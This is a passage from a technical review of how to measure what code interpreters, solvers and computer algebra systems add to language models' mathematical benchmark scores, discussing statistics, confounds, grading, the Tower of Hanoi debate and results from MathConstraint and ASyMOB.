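*AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether models can write mathematics in the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. Claude Opus 5 solved 211 of 341 tasks with the benchmark's own agent software and 218 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved 20 tasks only with Claude Code, which means it solved 13 only with the benchmark's software. An exact test on these two counts gives p = 0.30, so the lead of seven tasks could easily be luck. In 18 of the 20 tasks solved only with Claude Code, Opus 5 took the same mathematical approach with both agents, but stopped before finishing the proof when using the benchmark's software.

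### Noise and error bars

Some problems would switch between right and wrong even without a tool, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next token, does not fully prevent this. Bellam (2026) had nine open-weight models search software repositories for the code that needed fixing, with and without extra search tools, in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* When Bellam ran the same setup twice at zero temperature during development, 27 of 485 tasks had different results.

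It is better to run each problem several times in both conditions and compare the averages. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of solving a problem varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the problems. Two runs per problem then cut the variance of a score by a third, and four runs cut it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of problems. For the same reason, ten runs of 133 problems do not give 1,330 independent results. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping made the standard error a third of its correct size. The mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

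The same paper uses a null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model. For a tool study, this would mean running the model twice without the tool and treating the second run as if it had the tool. The measured gain should be close to zero, and the number of problems whose results differ between the two runs gives an estimate of how many to expect from noise alone.

Studies that test many models are also more likely to find a gain by chance. If a tool had no effect on any of fifteen models and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one gain being significant at the 0.05 level would be 54%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends one overall test first, followed by pairwise tests with a correction for their number. Bellam measured a gain of 2.6 points for Qwen3-32B, with an interval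 from 0.7 to 4.5, but counted it as unsupported because p was 0.056 after correction for all 27 tests in the study.

Official guidance on these measurements is recent. The US standards agency NIST released a draft on benchmark testing for comment in January 2026. In July, NAAIMES, a network of ten members including the United States, the European Union and Japan, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which recommends that evaluators run several trials per item and report uncertainty. It does not cover tests of tool-using agents, though it says many of its practices also apply to them.

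### Ceilings and selected problems

A gain of five points means different things at different levels. A rise from 90% to 95% removes half of the errors, while a rise from 40% to 45% removes a twelfth of them. The share of errors removed is

(tool accuracy − bare accuracy) / (100 − bare accuracy)

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an easy and a hard set of combinatorial problems, with and without a Python interpreter that included constraint solvers. With the interpreter, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 87.6% to 91.7% on the easy set and from 66.9% to 80.9% on the hard set. The gain in percentage points was more than three times as large on the hard set, but the interpreter removed fairly similar shares of the errors, a third on the easy set (from 33 to 22) and 42% on the hard set (from 109 to 63).

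Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling further. Davis and Aaronson's original key had the wrong answer for the zinc and salt problem, so even a perfect model would have scored below 100%.

Benchmark designers sometimes drop problems that a model can solve without tools, so that scores have room to rise when a tool is added. *TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) ran the small model Qwen3-4B without tools on several existing test sets and kept only the 500 hardest problems from each of the larger ones. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on several documents, the model's score fell from 0.44 on the full set to zero on the selected problems. Dropping problems also makes testing cheaper, but it removes those on which a tool could do harm, namely the ones the model could already solve. The model will also have missed some of the remaining problems by bad luck and would solve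 them on a second try, even without a tool. A fair comparison therefore needs a new run without tools on the selected problems, and preferably a different model to select them.

### What else changes when the tool is on

Even a precisely measured gain may not come from the tool's output, because a model with a tool may answer without calling it. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter did this on most of the calculation-free questions. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a study of image tools, splits both gains and losses by whether the model called the tool. If a model solves a problem that it failed before it had the tool, but does so without calling the tool, the improvement must come from chance or from something else that changed along with the tool.

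Adding a tool usually changes the prompt too. The prompt may become longer, or include worked examples or instructions to take more care. Pati and colleagues gave every model the same instructions in both conditions and added only a description of the tools. Bellam went further and used placebo tools, which had the same names and output format as the real ones but returned random pieces of code from the same repository. Most models did about as well with the placebo tools as with basic text search alone, and two small models did worse, by 2.0 and 4.4 points. So the gains in Bellam's study came from what the real tools returned. In mathematics, the closest equivalent might be an interpreter that returns an error message for every call.

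The form of the data can also differ between tests with and without a tool. In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026), models received the data as a file when they had Python and in the prompt when they did not. Python did not improve the results, even for models as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra. It may have been no use for the task, or reading the file may have cancelled out some of its benefit. Supplying the data in the same form both times would show which explanation is right.

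A model with a tool also gets more turns and writes more, so part of the gain could come from the extra reasoning or from the chance to try again. In Snopov and Magai's tests, models used between 4.5 and 99 times as many tokens with the tool as without it. The ratios were highest for models that wrote only about 2,400 tokens per problem without the tool. The control is a model without the tool but with the same token budget, which it can spend on a longer chain of thought or on several separate solutions and a vote. This control uses many tokens, but without it a study cannot separate the value of exact calculation from the value of extra reasoning or attempts.

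Some studies restrict the model without tools more directly. In *Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026), the baseline had to give its answer with no explanation or intermediate steps, while the other condition called for a Python program. Neither condition allowed ordinary prose, but a program can include intermediate steps. Pati and colleagues measured the largest gain, from 18.5% to 70.5%, in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they ran without extended thinking. They conclude that tools can partly substitute for reasoning. If so, the 52-point gain reflects what Python adds to a model that hardly reasons, and it would probably be smaller with extended thinking switched on. Testing each model with and without long reasoning, and with and without the tool, would show how much smaller. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report the reasoning setting with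 every result.

Writing a program may help a model organize a problem even if nothing runs the program. To test this, researchers can let the model write code but make it guess the output. *Chain of Methodologies* (2025) did so with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on problems from AIME, an American school competition. The model scored 25.4% when its code was run, 14.1% when it had to guess the output, and 23.3% when it wrote no code. Running the code therefore added 11 points compared with guessing, but only 2 compared with solving the problems in words. The guessing test exaggerates the tool's benefit unless the study also reports the model's score without code.

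Models are often given several tools at once, which makes it hard to measure the benefit of each. Snopov and Magai gave their agents SageMath, which is a computer algebra system (CAS), a service for looking up its documentation, and a prompt that made them alternate between reasoning and tool calls. They say the gains "cannot be attributed to CAS access alone". *AutoformBench* separates the effects by removing tools one at a time under the same settings and grader. With two tools, it is best to test all four combinations (neither, each alone, and both) because their benefits can overlap. For Qwen3-4B, Bellam found a gain of 10.4 points from a search by meaning and 7.8 from a map of how the code fits together, but only 10.1 from both at once, so removing just the map would have made it look useless.

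The result also depends on the tool budget, which limits calls, running time or tokens. Pati and colleagues allowed eight rounds of calls, and when they replayed the logs with only four, some models lost up to 37 points. Since each measured gain applies to one budget, a study should report gains for several budgets or at least state which one it used.

In consumer products, a model that is meant to be tested without tools may still use one, because a chat program can run Python without the user asking for it. It is unclear, for example, whether o1-preview had a tool in Davis's 2024 retest. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the developer interface with tool calls forbidden. If they also keep complete logs, as NAAIMES recommends, others can check that the model made no calls.

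Contamination can make the measured gain too small if the model has memorized an answer and doesn't need the tool, or too large if a tool with internet access might find the answer on a web page. Researchers can address this by using new problems and blocking internet access. Bellam added 300 tasks dating from after the release of every model in the study. Qwen3-4B scored 17.7% on these without any access to the code and 18.7% with basic search, because the problem description often names the place to fix. A good score without tools is therefore weak evidence of memorization. Pati and colleagues kept their answer-checking software out of the interpreter because a model could have used it to test guesses.

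### How the grading can favour one side

NAAIMES recommends using the same graders and criteria for all the outputs in a comparison. This is necessary, but even the same grader can treat the two conditions differently.

Exact match accepts only the answer as written in the key, so scores depend heavily on format. If the key has 1/3 and a program prints 0.3333333333, the model using the program loses a point for a correct answer. In Bellam's study, strict matching would have favoured the tools, because they printed locations in the required format and the models could copy them. During development, 46% of the locations models submitted were invalid when they used basic search, compared with 13% when they had the code map. Bellam corrected the format using fixed rules before grading.

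For numerical answers, allowing a tolerance solves the format problem but hides small errors. The entropy program that stopped after a thousand terms would pass under Davis and Aaronson's 1% rule, since 2.348 is 0.6% too low. A loose tolerance also accepts rounding errors from a model without tools, which reduces the measured benefit of the tool.

Formulas need a test of symbolic equivalence. The grader subtracts the model's answer from the correct one and uses a computer algebra system to simplify the difference. If the result is zero, the answer is right. But the system may fail to reduce the difference to zero even when the two formulas are equivalent. Snopov and Magai therefore passed every answer that their checker rejected to three language models, which decided by majority vote. The models accepted 747 answers, almost a third of all answers finally counted as correct. Without this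 second check, the scores would have been far too low, perhaps especially for models without tools, because their formulas have not passed through similar software.

Model judges can read any format, but they make mistakes of their own. Snopov and Magai's three judges agreed unanimously in 97.2% of cases, though they could still share a blind spot, and all three were also among the models under test. A judge that sees the whole solution might be swayed by a page of code and output. It is safer to show it only the final answer, without saying which condition produced it, and to have people check a sample. (Snopov and Magai inspected 30% of the judged cases by hand.)

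When the task is to construct something, such as a timetable or a graph, a program can check the result directly. Pati and colleagues add the model's solution to the original conditions and run a solver, so any valid solution counts, even if it differs from the reference solution. When a model used up its eight rounds without submitting an answer, they chose to extract one from its last message. This happened 88 times with GPT-5.5, and 67 of the extracted answers were correct. If they had counted those 67 as failures, GPT-5.5's score with tools would have dropped from 266 to 199, below the 220 problems it solved without them.

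## Why can running code solve problems that writing out the steps cannot?

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs on the first one, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a disc on a smaller one. To free the largest disc, the player first has to move the other n − 1 discs to the middle peg. Then the largest disc moves once, and the other n − 1 discs go on top of it. So the smallest number of moves for n discs is

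T(n) = 2·T(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. A Python program that lists all the moves follows the same reasoning:

```python
def move(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print(n, start, goal)
        move(n - 1, spare, start, goal)

move(15, 1, 2, 3)
```

Changing the 15 to 20 leaves the program the same length but increases its output to more than a million moves. A model without a tool has to write every move itself. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimates about ten tokens per move, so the fifteen-disc solution takes about 328,000 tokens.

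A model is likely to make a mistake long before it runs out of space. If it gets each move right with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of solving the whole puzzle with n discs is q to the power 2ⁿ − 1. One more disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. If a model succeeds 90% of the time at one size, its success rate would fall to about 81% with one more disc, then to 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% with each further disc, even though it is as accurate on each move as before.

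*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example in which Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempted the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs. Its first 22 moves were correct. On move 23 it tried to put disc 5 on top of disc 3, and it continued to make illegal moves until move 63, when its output stated that all the discs had arrived, although seven discs need at least 127 moves.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

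In June 2025, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle was at the centre of a public argument about whether language models reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. These models write a long chain of thought before they answer. They attempted Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles without tools, 25 times at each of several increasing sizes, and a simulator checked every move.

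On Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight discs and soon solved none of the puzzles. Near that point they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well under their 64,000-token limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models fail to develop reasoning that generalizes.

Many readers blamed the length of the answers. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, thought the models ran out of output tokens. That would explain failures with thirteen or more discs, which need over 80,000 tokens, but not with eight, which need only about 2,550. Lawsen, whose comment was largely written with Claude Opus, acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short. One model had broken off its list "to avoid making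 this too long". But stopping early doesn't produce an illegal move, and Shojaee and colleagues report in a revised version of their paper that with eight discs the first error came at around move 40 of 255.

Accumulating errors are a better explanation. The forum post *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* criticizes the Apple paper for overlooking mundane explanations such as this one. Shojaee and colleagues reply that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at temperature zero, but a model can make mistakes even without randomness, because the most likely token can be wrong. They have stronger evidence that the error rate isn't constant, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten discs but fewer than 50 with twelve. If every move carried the same risk, the first error would come equally early in both puzzles. So the longer puzzles probably also made each move harder.

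The difficulty in River Crossing is finding the moves, not the length of the solution. Three actors and their three agents have to cross a river in a boat for two, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The shortest solution has 11 crossings, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four. A program can find the moves by brute force, because each of the six people and the boat is on one bank or the other, which gives at most 2⁷ = 128 positions to search.

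Lawsen pointed out that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet the models got zero for not finding one. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which repeated the tests on two of the puzzles, makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these cases, along with Tower of Hanoi above twelve discs, but accuracy still collapses at smaller sizes.

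Several of the replies let the models use code. Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a Lua function that prints the fifteen-disc solution. The models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) of the drug company Pfizer blame the text-only test. The news site The Decoder reports that the models in their experiments solved harder puzzles when they had tools. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) gave a Python interpreter and a scratchpad to three ordinary models and their reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better at every level of difficulty. In Apple's test without tools, the ordinary models had matched or beaten the reasoning versions on easy puzzles, and both had failed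 on the hardest.

Shojaee and colleagues answer that tools would defeat the purpose of their test. A teacher who sets an integral to be solved by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. They add that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. This is a fair objection to Lawsen's experiment. The program for Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, so reproducing it is weak evidence that a model could devise a method for an unfamiliar puzzle. But the objection also weakens Apple's conclusion, because the models could state a correct method but couldn't carry it out over hundreds of steps, which also explains why putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

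### Does a tool enlarge what a model can do?

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, try to turn this intuition into a proof. They start from the support of a model, which is the set of all texts y that it can produce with a probability above zero when given a problem x:

supp(p) = { y : p(y | x) > 0 }

Lin and Xu build on an earlier result that reinforcement learning on checked answers only shifts probability between texts the model could already produce and cannot add new ones. They argue that a tool can overcome this limit.

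On this definition, however, a tool has nothing to add. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, however tiny, so every possible text has a probability above zero, including every correct solution. The support of the bare model is already complete. Lin and Xu's theorem therefore uses a threshold ε and counts only texts that are at least that likely:

supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }

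The theorem is that for some threshold and some family of problems, this set is strictly larger with a tool. The proof has two steps. One is that the larger set contains the smaller, since a tool-augmented model can ignore the tool and write whatever the bare model would have written. The other is an example of a text that only the tool-augmented model can realistically produce. It uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that assigns each input a random string of m bits and always returns the same string for the same input. If a problem asks for one of these strings, the tool-augmented model can query the box, while the bare model has to guess. For a solution y that contains the string,

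q(y | x) = p(y | x) · 2⁻ᵐ

where q is the bare model and p is the same model with the tool. For a string of 256 bits, the factor is about 10⁻⁷⁷, so it is easy to choose a threshold between the two probabilities.

Both steps have a gap. The first holds when counting all solutions with probability above zero, but not when counting only those above ε. A model's probabilities add up to 1, so giving some probability to tool calls leaves less for solutions in words, and a few of these can drop below ε. In practice, the model would then solve some problems only without the tool.

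The gap in the second step matters more for Python. A random oracle holds information that nobody can work out, so it is more like a database than a calculator. Lin and Xu call it an idealization of hash functions such as SHA-256, which turn any input into a string that looks random. But SHA-256 is a published procedure, and a model could in principle work through it in writing, as it could with anything else that Python computes. So the theorem doesn't show that a code interpreter makes the impossible possible, and the argument for code interpreters rests on practical limits.

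Lin and Xu have a second theorem about such a limit. It sets a token budget that covers the prompt, the model's own writing, and everything that goes into and comes out of the tool. Two solutions count as the same strategy if they carry out the same basic algorithm, and a strategy is feasible if the model can produce at least one version of it that fits in the budget. An algorithm with n steps takes a few dozen tokens to write as a loop, whatever the size of n, but at least about n tokens to write out in words. For any budget, there is therefore a problem size at which the program still fits and the written version doesn't.

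Running code saves tokens when the result is short, or when it goes into a file or straight to the user, as with Lawsen's Lua function. A program that prints 32,767 moves back to the model saves very few, because the tool's output counts towards the token budget. Running time is also a limit. A program that made ten million moves a second would need about 58,000 years to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 64 discs.

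The theorem also compares strategies, and a problem may have a shorter one. Suppose the question is which disc moves at step 20,000 of the fifteen-disc Tower of Hanoi solution. A simulation must go through all 20,000 steps. But the disc's number is always one more than the number of times the step number can be halved without a remainder. 20,000 can be halved five times, so disc 6 moves, and no program is needed.

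Even one of Lin and Xu's showcase problems has such a shortcut. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, and it fits exactly into a circle of radius a + b. For how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers up to 100, is this possible? Their model set x = a/(a + b) and derived

m·arcsin(x/2) + n·arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

It then had Python test all 10,000 pairs for a solution, and the program printed 940. The pairs can also be counted by hand. The left side is smaller than π at x = 0 if n is below 6, at x = 1 if m is below 6, and at x = ½ if m + n is at most 12. Sorting the pairs by these three comparisons (with some care when m or n is exactly 6) gives 940 too. The program was useful because the model could get the answer without finding these comparisons.

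The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorems. Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems with a Python interpreter, and compared it with Qwen3-8B answering in words. The test sets were two years of AIME and the 512 hardest suitable problems from a larger olympiad collection. Each answer could be up to 16,384 tokens long. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries:

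| Test set | One try, words | One try, Python | 256 tries, words | 256 tries, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Olympiad problems | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On the olympiad problems, the gap between the two models hardly closed as the number of tries grew. It should have closed if the tool only made the model more reliable, because a model that can solve a problem at all will eventually do so. After 256 tries, 15.4% of the problems had been solved only by the tool-augmented model, and 1.8% only by the text model. The AIME results are weaker evidence, since each year has only 30 problems and the gaps after 256 tries are two and three problems.

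Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well a standard algorithm suits each olympiad problem. The gap between running code and writing out the steps was widest on the problems best suited to one, but even on the most abstract problems it was about 9 points after 256 tries. They describe the model using code to test guesses on small cases before looking for a proof, which it could not do with a plain calculator.

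These comparisons change two things at once, since the model with Python had been through extra training and the text model had not. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only version, so they could easily have checked the effect of training, but they left that version out of this test. They point to earlier findings that such training raises a text model's score on one try but not on many. If that holds here, the gap after 256 tries would be hard to explain by training.

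### Is it the code or the running of it?

In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separate the benefit of writing a program from the benefit of running it. They gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, graph problems and scheduling, and ran each problem three times in three ways. The model either reasoned in words with code forbidden, wrote a Python program and worked out its output in words, or had Python run that same program.

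| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 17.21% |
| Writing code and simulating it | 17.37% |
| Writing code and running it | 48.84% |

Writing code without running it made practically no difference (95% interval −0.30 to 0.61 points), while running the code added 31.47 points (29.20 to 33.71). *Chain of Methodologies* had earlier found that guessing a program's output was much worse than solving the problem in words, but that test used a single small model.

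Tong and colleagues break the gain from running the code into two parts. Let C mean that the program gives the right answer when Python runs it. Let e be the chance that the model's simulation of such a program goes wrong, and r the chance that the simulation reaches the right answer although the program does not. Then

gain from running = P(C)·e − P(not C)·r = 33.08 − 1.61 = 31.47

The second part is the benefit of letting the model give the final answer. It can then detect an error in its program and still answer correctly, but this was rare. In 70% of Python failures, the program returned a wrong answer rather than crashing or running out of time, so the interpreter usually gave no sign of an error.

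The gain was largest on six tasks with no known fast general algorithm, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Accuracy on these tasks rose from 16.8% to 69.7%. On ten other tasks, every method scored zero, even with the code running. Some of these were sorting tasks, which Python can do with a single command, so the problem may have been the answer format or the checking.

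The six models were not the strongest of their time (GPT-4o mini was one of them), so stronger models may not gain as much. Tong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on 350 of the problems. It solved 42.6% when it reasoned in words, 41.4% when it simulated code and 54.0% when it ran code. The last figure excludes 26 problems without a usable result. If those count as failures, it falls to 50.0%, and running the code would add about 9 points over simulating it. They also tested Claude Opus 4.6, but more than half of its results with code are missing, which is too many for a fair comparison.

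### 329 problems and a solver

Most of these tasks have a standard algorithm that a model may know by heart. MathConstraint, a test that Pati and colleagues published in May 2026, depends more on searching. Its hard set has 329 problems of 39 types, and each asks for an object that meets certain conditions, or for the answer that no such object exists. One type is the Golomb ruler, where the distance between each pair of marks must be different. The shortest ruler with four marks has length 6, with marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6, and the shortest with five marks has length 11. Checking a proposed ruler with five marks takes ten subtractions, but showing that none of length 10 exists requires ruling out all 84 ways of placing the three inner marks. The problems in the test are far bigger. A solver established in advance that 228 have a solution and 101 do not.

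Twelve models attempted every problem once without tools and once with a Python interpreter, which they could use for up to eight rounds, with each run limited to a minute. The interpreter included SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions, and the SMT solver Z3, which also handles conditions about numbers. With a solver, the model has to state the conditions but doesn't need to know how to satisfy them.

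| Model | Bare model | With Python | Tool gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% | 21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% | 52.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% | 8.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.4% | 66.3% | 18.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9% | 62.3% | 37.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9% | 59.9% | 24.0 |
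| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.0% | 36.5% | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% | −3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% | 31.9% | 23.4 |

Pati and colleagues give the average gain as 28 points, and in one place they seem to mean all twelve models. That figure is correct for the six they call frontier models (GPT-5.5, the two Claude models, the two Gemini models and Grok). The average gain is 11.2 points for the other six and 19.6 for all twelve. The gains of the two DeepSeek models and the loss of GPT-OSS-120B are small enough to be due to chance.

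Sonnet, which ran without extended thinking, gained the most. About 60% of its programs, and 47% of GPT-5.5's, were plain loops that tried one possibility after another instead of using a solver, so much of the benefit came from brute force.

Part of GPT-5.5's gain is again related to output length. Without tools, it failed on 109 problems and hit its output limit on 55 of them. With Python, it hit the limit ten times, wrote less than half as much on average, and cost 15 cents per problem instead of 28. Solving all 55 would have raised its score without tools above its score with Python. A higher limit is unlikely to have achieved that, but it could well have made the gain smaller.

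### Saying that a solution exists and finding one

A model can correctly say that a problem has a solution but still give a wrong one. Pati and colleagues measure this with the witness gap, where a witness is an object that proves a solution exists by meeting all the conditions. The gap is the share of problems where the model is right about whether a solution exists, minus the share where its whole answer is accepted. Without tools, Sonnet was right about existence on 72.0% of the problems but had only 18.5% of its answers accepted, a gap of 53.5 points.

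Pati and colleagues conclude that deciding whether a solution exists is easier than constructing one. This is plausible, but Sonnet's score is poor evidence for it. Always answering that a solution exists would be right on 69.3% of the problems, and Sonnet scored barely higher. It was right on only 17% of the problems without a solution.

With tools, Sonnet's gap shrinks to 21 points, which still leaves 70 problems with an invalid solution, although they also write that the gap closes. GPT-5.5's gap didn't shrink (12 points without tools and 13 with them), because Python helped it about equally with both parts of the task.

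Splitting the scores by whether a solution exists changes the picture for the weaker models:

| Model | Solvable, bare | Solvable, with Python | Unsolvable, bare | Unsolvable, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 66% | 17% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% | 21% | 95% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 4% | 25% | 96% |

Llama's 23-point gain with Python is little evidence that it became better at solving problems. It got nearly all of the unsolvable problems right and nearly all of the solvable ones wrong, as a model would if it nearly always answered that there is no solution. Always giving that answer would score 30.7%, and Llama scored 31.9%. GPT-OSS-120B's total fell with Python, although it became better at the harder part of the task, finding solutions. Without tools, it had also earned most of its points on the unsolvable problems.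 With Python, it found about 14 more solutions but lost about 24 of those easy points.

### Fewer rounds

To see how much the scores depend on the tool budget, Pati and colleagues replayed the recorded runs and cut them off after k rounds. They call the result SIM@k. If vᵢ is 1 when the answer to problem i was accepted and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ is the number of rounds that the model used before it submitted that answer, then

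SIM@k = (1/329) · Σ vᵢ · [rᵢ ≤ k]

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that came in round six counts for SIM@8 but not for SIM@4.

| Model | Bare model | SIM@1 | SIM@2 | SIM@4 | SIM@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 19.5% | 41.0% | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 3.3% | 30.4% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 0.0% | 6.1% | 33.7% | 70.5% |
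| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% | 45.3% | 66.6% |

Sonnet loses 37 points, the most of any model, when it gets four rounds instead of eight. It usually needed several rounds of writing, running and correcting code to solve a problem.

The models weren't told there was a limit, so SIM@k underestimates what they could do with fewer rounds. A model told it had only four rounds could skip some of its experiments and submit earlier. GPT-5.5's four-round score of 63.2% is clearly too low, because it scored 66.9% with no tool and could have matched that by not using Python. To test a lower limit fairly, researchers would have to tell the models about it and run them again. Testing more than eight rounds would be just as useful, because most of the scores were still rising when the runs ended.

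## How much does a computer algebra system help with symbolic mathematics?

A computer algebra system works with formulas, so it can return ln 2 where an ordinary program prints 0.693147. Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026), in *ASyMOB*, a test of symbolic mathematics presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, give this integral as a sample problem:

∫₁² eˣ(x − 1) / (x(x + eˣ)) dx

A person can solve it by noticing the fraction u = eˣ/x, whose derivative is eˣ(x − 1)/x². Dividing the top and bottom of the integrand by x² turns it into u′/(1 + u), and the integral of that is ln(1 + u). As x goes from 1 to 2, u goes from e to e²/2, so the answer is

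ln((2 + e²)/(2 + 2e)) ≈ 0.233

A computer algebra system works through a list of methods. The commercial system Maple has 13 integration methods and tries them in sequence until one succeeds, according to *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025). Some methods have a short test that can rule them out in advance.

To find a limit, a computer algebra system can replace the functions with power series. Another ASyMOB problem asks for the limit of (2·tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²) as x approaches zero. Setting x to zero doesn't work, because the base approaches 1 while the exponent grows without bound. The power series for the tangent shows that for small x the base is about 1 + x²/12, so its logarithm is about x²/12. Multiplying this by 3/x² gives 1/4, so the limit is e^(1/4), or about 1.284.

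These methods can fail on a problem that a person can solve. The list may not include the right substitution, or the search for one may run out of time. A system also can't simplify √(a²) to a unless a is known to be non-negative. The mathematician Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide, for every formula built from the standard functions, whether it equals zero. Systems therefore rely on collections of rules, which can miss a cancellation that a person would see.

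This also makes answers harder to check. In principle, differentiating an integral should give back the original function, but the check depends on good simplification software, as Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2025) point out in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*. For one ASyMOB problem, Mathematica returns e^(½(log x − 2 log 2)), which is another way to write ½√x.

### 100 problems and 35,268 variants

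ASyMOB starts from 100 university-level problems: 30 integrals, 23 differential equations, 22 series, 15 limits and 10 problems on hypergeometric functions. Shalyt and colleagues took 55 of them from existing tests and olympiads and wrote the other 45. The problems contain almost no words, so a model can't fail by misreading a written scenario.

Shalyt and colleagues then added symbols to each problem without changing the method of solution. With four positive constants, the sample integral becomes

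∫ A·e^(Fx)·(Fx − 1) / (Fx·(B·e^(Fx) + FGx)) dx, from x = 1/F to x = 2/F

The same idea works with u = e^(Fx)/(Fx), which turns the integral into (A/F)·∫ du/(Bu + G), with u again going from e to e²/2. The answer is

(A/(BF)) · ln((e²B + 2G) / (2(eB + G)))

If all four constants are 1, this is the original answer.

Other variants have whole numbers of up to ten digits in place of the symbols, or complicated expressions that always equal 1. An easy one is sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax). A harder one is

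sinh(log(Ax + √(A²x² + 1))) / (Ax)

Here the logarithm is the inverse function of sinh, so the top is simply Ax. Including the originals, there are 35,368 problems.

Shalyt and colleagues tested 13 models, five of them both with and without code, for a total of 18 sets of results. They accepted an answer if it passed a symbolic equivalence test or matched the reference answer at five random sets of values.

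| Type of problem | Number | Average success of the models | SymPy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 100 | 74.6% | 100% |
| Added symbols | 1,348 | 58.3% | 56.7% |
| Added numbers | 4,590 | 57.2% | 65.2% |
| Repeated draws of two- and three-digit numbers | 10,000 | 49.5% | 57.8% |
| Disguised ones | 19,330 | 41.9% | 21.9% |
| All | 35,368 | 46.8% | 39.2% |

(SymPy's perfect score on the original problems means little, because Shalyt and colleagues used computer algebra systems to validate those problems when they chose them.)

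The drop from 74.6% to 46.8% depends on the mix of problems, since more than half of them contain added expressions that simplify to 1. These are artificial, although similar clutter appears in the middle of long calculations. But adding symbols alone lowered the models' scores by 16 points on average. Some models did much worse even when every added symbol was the number 1, which leaves the problem mathematically unchanged. Shalyt and colleagues suspect that the models rely on memorized patterns. When the prompt included the original problem and its answer, GPT-4o improved by 27 points on these trivial variants but by only about 5 on harder ones, so remembering the original problem doesn't help much with the harder variants.

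### Results with code allowed and forbidden

| Model | Original problems, no code | Original problems, code | All problems, no code | All problems, code | Change on all problems, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 76% | 16.8% | 35.3% | +18.5 |
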